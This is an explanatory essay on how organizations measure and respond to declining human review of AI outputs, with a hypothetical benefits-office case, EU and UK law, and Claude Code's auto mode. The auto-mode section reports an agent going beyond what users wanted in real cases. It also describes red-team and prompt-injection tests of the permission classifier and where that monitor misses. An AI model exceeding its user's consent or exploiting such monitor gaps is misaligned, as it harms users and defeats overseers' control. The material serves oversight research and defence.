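False alarms also add up when each reviewer has a separate total. With one planted error a day and a limit of 30, a reviewer whose catch rate stays at 80% triggers a false alarm about once in ten years. A company with 200 such reviewers would get about 19 a year, and each would put a reviewer under suspicion whose work had not changed. If a reviewer's catch rate did fall to 70%, the alarm would take 118 working days on average to go off.

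## How an organization can monitor and act on the decay of its own oversight

An organization can get a baseline for its reviewers' performance only by measuring it early, before long use of an AI system has changed how they work. If it starts measuring after an incident, it may learn that reviewers catch 60% of errors, but not whether they used to catch more.

### A monitoring program

Before launch, the organization should write down which errors the review is meant to catch, the lowest catch rate it will accept for each, and what it will do if the rate falls below that minimum. If managers set the minimum later, they may choose one that their team already meets. Someone who isn't responsible for the speed of the work should run the measurements.

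The organization measures its baseline in the first weeks of use by planting errors among the AI's suggestions and having experts grade a random sample of the real ones. This gives the reviewers' catch rate, their false-rejection rate and the AI's error rate. Reviewers may be unusually careful with a new tool, or still learning it, so the organization should check that the weekly results have settled before using them as the baseline.

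Each log entry should include the versions of the model and the screen, the reviewer's time on shift, the evidence she opened, and the item's type and difficulty, which someone assigns before the AI processes the item. The log should also include suggestions that took effect without review, such as those a standing rule allowed.

The organization can continuously track signals that are easy to collect, such as approvals made too fast for the reviewer to have read the item. To keep measuring the catch rate, it also needs a steady supply of planted errors and a graded sample every few months. After a model update, the organization should repeat the whole baseline measurement, with new planted errors based on the new model's mistakes.

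### One team's year

In a hypothetical city benefits office, an AI system reads applicants' payslips and suggests their monthly income. Ten reviewers each check 100 suggestions a day against the payslips. The software shows each reviewer one planted error a day, tells her it was planted after she decides, and keeps it out of the payment system.

In the first six weeks, the reviewers catch 240 of 300 planted errors (80%). Experts also grade 600 real suggestions and find that 60 are wrong and 540 are correct. The reviewers caught 45 of the wrong ones (75%) and rejected 27 of the correct ones (5%). The catch rate may be higher for planted errors because they are slightly easier to spot than real ones, or the difference may be chance.

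One week in April, the team catches only 30 of 50 planted errors, which triggers the weekly alarm. Before questioning any reviewers, the office examines the planted errors. Twenty came from a new batch in which the AI had counted a yearly bonus as monthly pay. The reviewers caught six of those and 24 of the other 30, which is their usual 80%. Over the next two weeks, they catch 81 of 100 planted errors of the older kinds. The alarm was false, because the catch rate fell only when the test became harder. But the office learned that its reviewers rarely notice misread bonuses, so it adds the bonus to the screen.

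In July, the supplier installs a new model, and the acceptance rate rises from 88% to 92.5%. A second baseline shows that the AI's error rate has fallen from 10% to about 5%. The reviewers catch 78% of planted errors, which is too close to the earlier 80% to count as a change.

In September, the department head raises the daily target from 100 suggestions to 120. By the end of the month, reviewers are approving 15% of suggestions without opening a payslip, up from 4%, and the running total of missed errors sets off the alarm. This time the planted errors are no harder than before. The office collects new results in October, because the results that set off an alarm tend to exaggerate the decline. Reviewers catch 138 of 200 planted errors, 76 of 100 in the mornings and 62 of 100 in the afternoons.

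The faster pace is the most obvious explanation, but the reviewers have also had nine months to get used to the AI. To separate the two effects, the office has each reviewer work four weeks at the old pace and four at the new one, in random order.

| Period | Planted errors caught | Acceptance rate | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 240 of 300 (80%) | 88% | First baseline |
| One week in April | 30 of 50 (60%) | 88% | False alarm, harder planted errors |
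| July–August | 234 of 300 (78%) | 92.5% | Better model |
| October | 138 of 200 (69%) | 94% | Real decline |
| November–December, old pace | 160 of 200 (80%) | 92.5% | Recovery |
| November–December, new pace | 136 of 200 (68%) | 94% | Decline continues |

When reviewers work at the old pace, their catch rate recovers, so lost skill and growing trust in the AI can't explain much of the decline. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, the faster pace lets through about 16 errors per 1,000 suggestions instead of 10, so the office goes back to 100 suggestions a day.

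The acceptance rate rose by 4.5 points when the model improved and by only 1.5 points when review got worse, so an organization tracking only that rate would have suspected the wrong month. Reviewing the planted errors takes about 200 hours over the year, and grading suggestions for the two baselines takes another 200 if experts need ten minutes per suggestion. Together, these tasks take 2% of the team's working time, not counting the time spent writing planted errors and investigating alarms.

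### What the law requires

No current EU or UK rule appears to explicitly require that an organization using AI measure how many errors its reviewers catch. The EU AI Act comes closest, but its main provisions on human review, Articles 14 and 26, don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

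Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. McClune (2026) complains in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* that nobody says exactly how to do this or enforce it. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, but that minimum is too short to compare a reviewer's work in January with her work the following December.

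Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale by collecting performance data throughout a system's lifetime and evaluating whether it still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. A provider would struggle to do this well without some evidence of how review works in practice, but the article doesn't specify a catch rate. Article 72 has applied since August 2, 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet because the 2026 amendment postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. The European Commission must publish a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027, and could use it to ask for evidence that review works.

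A system already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. Technical standards could eventually define effective oversight. However, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

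Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. Under European regulators' 2018 guidance, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If a benefits office's review becomes nominal, its decisions could therefore become "solely automated" without any change in procedure. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to Article 22.

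The 2025 EDPS paper goes further than these rules, though it doesn't interpret the law. It recommends regular external audits of how much people depend on a system's output, and calls for standard measures of whether oversight detects and corrects errors. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Like any acceptance rate, that figure doesn't show how often the police were right to follow them. The paper also describes a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux that organizations publish the results of tests of their human oversight, which would be direct evidence of whether review works.

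The UK relaxed its rules on automated decision-making on February 5, 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) describes a shift from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The quality of review still matters, because draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, treats a decision as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the draft expects organizations to be able to demonstrate compliance. An employer that relies on its reviewers to stay outside these rules would presumably need evidence that their review is meaningful. Many employers may lack that evidence, since the ICO studied more than 30 and found that they often relied solely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according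 to the law firm A&O Shearman.

### Responses when the catch rate falls

The benefits office could reverse the decline in its oversight because its own target had caused it. When the cause is less obvious, there is much less evidence that the usual remedies work.

One remedy is to ask for fewer, better-chosen reviews. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people decide only at set points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It cites a Singaporean framework with four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits set by the user. Several AI companies have built similar systems, but this doesn't show that people catch more errors this way. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer and more suspicious prompts were no better at refusing the bad ones. Asking people to approve plans may be more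 promising than asking them to approve single commands, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. An organization should judge reliability from independent grading of the agent's actions, because inattentive reviewers will make almost any agent look reliable.

Breaks should help with fatigue within a shift, as the telephone call did in Mackworth's experiment. No long trial seems to have tested whether breaks or rotation between tasks maintain the catch rate for AI suggestions over months. An organization that plants errors could run its own trial by scheduling breaks at random times and comparing catch rates just before and after them. In the benefits office, this trial would show whether breaks could narrow the gap between mornings and afternoons.

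The EDPS suggests that, when time allows, reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the system's. This showed no sign of helping in the trial with heart sounds, so it makes more sense to do it on a sample of cases, to measure how much reviewers rely on the system, than to require it for every case.

The case for regular practice without AI rests mostly on Bainbridge's argument that unused skills deteriorate and on the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result has other possible explanations. Training has slightly more direct support, because the EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias. An organization that collects its AI's past mistakes to plant as tests for reviewers can also use them to train reviewers.

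If none of this restores the catch rate, the organization should stop counting on its reviewers as a safeguard. The EDPS similarly recommends treating a system as if it were operating on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

### Replacing review with an automated check

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on those plans.

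Auto mode allows low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, without a check, because the developer can usually undo a change there. A classifier checks everything else, first in a quick pass that errs toward blocking, then in a slower pass over anything the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but false justification can't influence it. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the tool returns to manual approval.

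The main evidence for the change is the experiment in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. Anthropic also reports that auto mode's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length. The safety company Apollo Research then attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it improved even on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

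In a third test, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it looks, because the models' own resistance explains most of the result. Even without permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%.

An automated check is also much easier to monitor than a person. A company can run thousands of planted commands through a classifier after every update, at any hour, without tiring a reviewer or invading anyone's privacy.

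The best argument against the change comes from Anthropic's own tests. In an earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Anthropic's agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and later versions may do better. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and the user is best placed to know whether they have.

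Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and it still advises people to review such changes themselves. The new default could weaken oversight for developers who read every command, unless they turn it off. A company should therefore measure its own developers' catch rate and compare it with the classifier's, instead of assuming its developers are as inattentive as the testers. The evidence for auto mode also comes from Anthropic or firms working with it, so a company with sensitive systems has good reason to run its own test.

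When the tool returns to manual approval after repeated signs of trouble, the person taking over may not have approved a command for weeks and may not know what the agent has been doing. Bainbridge warned about this kind of takeover, so a company should plant errors among these approval prompts too.

A benefits office that copied this approach and replaced its reviewers with a classifier would be making solely automated decisions under data protection law, and would need a legal basis and safeguards for them.

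### Surveillance, quotas and pressure for speed

This kind of monitoring records what each employee opens, how long she looks and what she misses. To limit the surveillance that Mitchell and colleagues warn about, an organization can agree with its staff in advance on how it will use the data. It can also report results by team, show each reviewer her own results privately, and delete individual records after a fixed period. The agreement should also say when someone may look at an individual's record and how many planted errors that requires.

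Punishing reviewers for single misses would teach them to reject anything doubtful. The EDPS recommends asking what in the system allowed a failure before blaming the operator. In the benefits office, the answer was the daily target.

Quotas for disagreement are worse. Suppose the office required its reviewers to reject at least 10% of suggestions after the July update. They were already rejecting about 7.5%, including three-quarters of the wrong ones. If they met the quota by rejecting more at random, they would make about 74 extra rejections per 3,000 suggestions, and only one would be justified. The other 73 applicants would wait longer for no reason. The office would see the problem in its measurements, because the quota would raise the catch rate by only about 0.7 percentage points but the false-rejection rate by about 2.6.

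People can also use AI to do the checking. McClune cites a report that several contractors who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to grade them. If the experts who grade an organization's samples did the same, the results could measure how much two AI systems agree instead of how often the first one is right.

The hardest problem may be that managers often benefit from fast approval while others bear the consequences of the errors. McClune argues that workplaces penalize the person the AI Act expects to override the system. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and followed unfair recommendations about as readily as fair ones. Training reviewers to be more careful won't help much if their employer rewards the opposite. Senior managers should see the catch rate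 in the same report as the number of cases processed, and the department that sets the pace should pay from its own budget to correct the errors reviewers miss.
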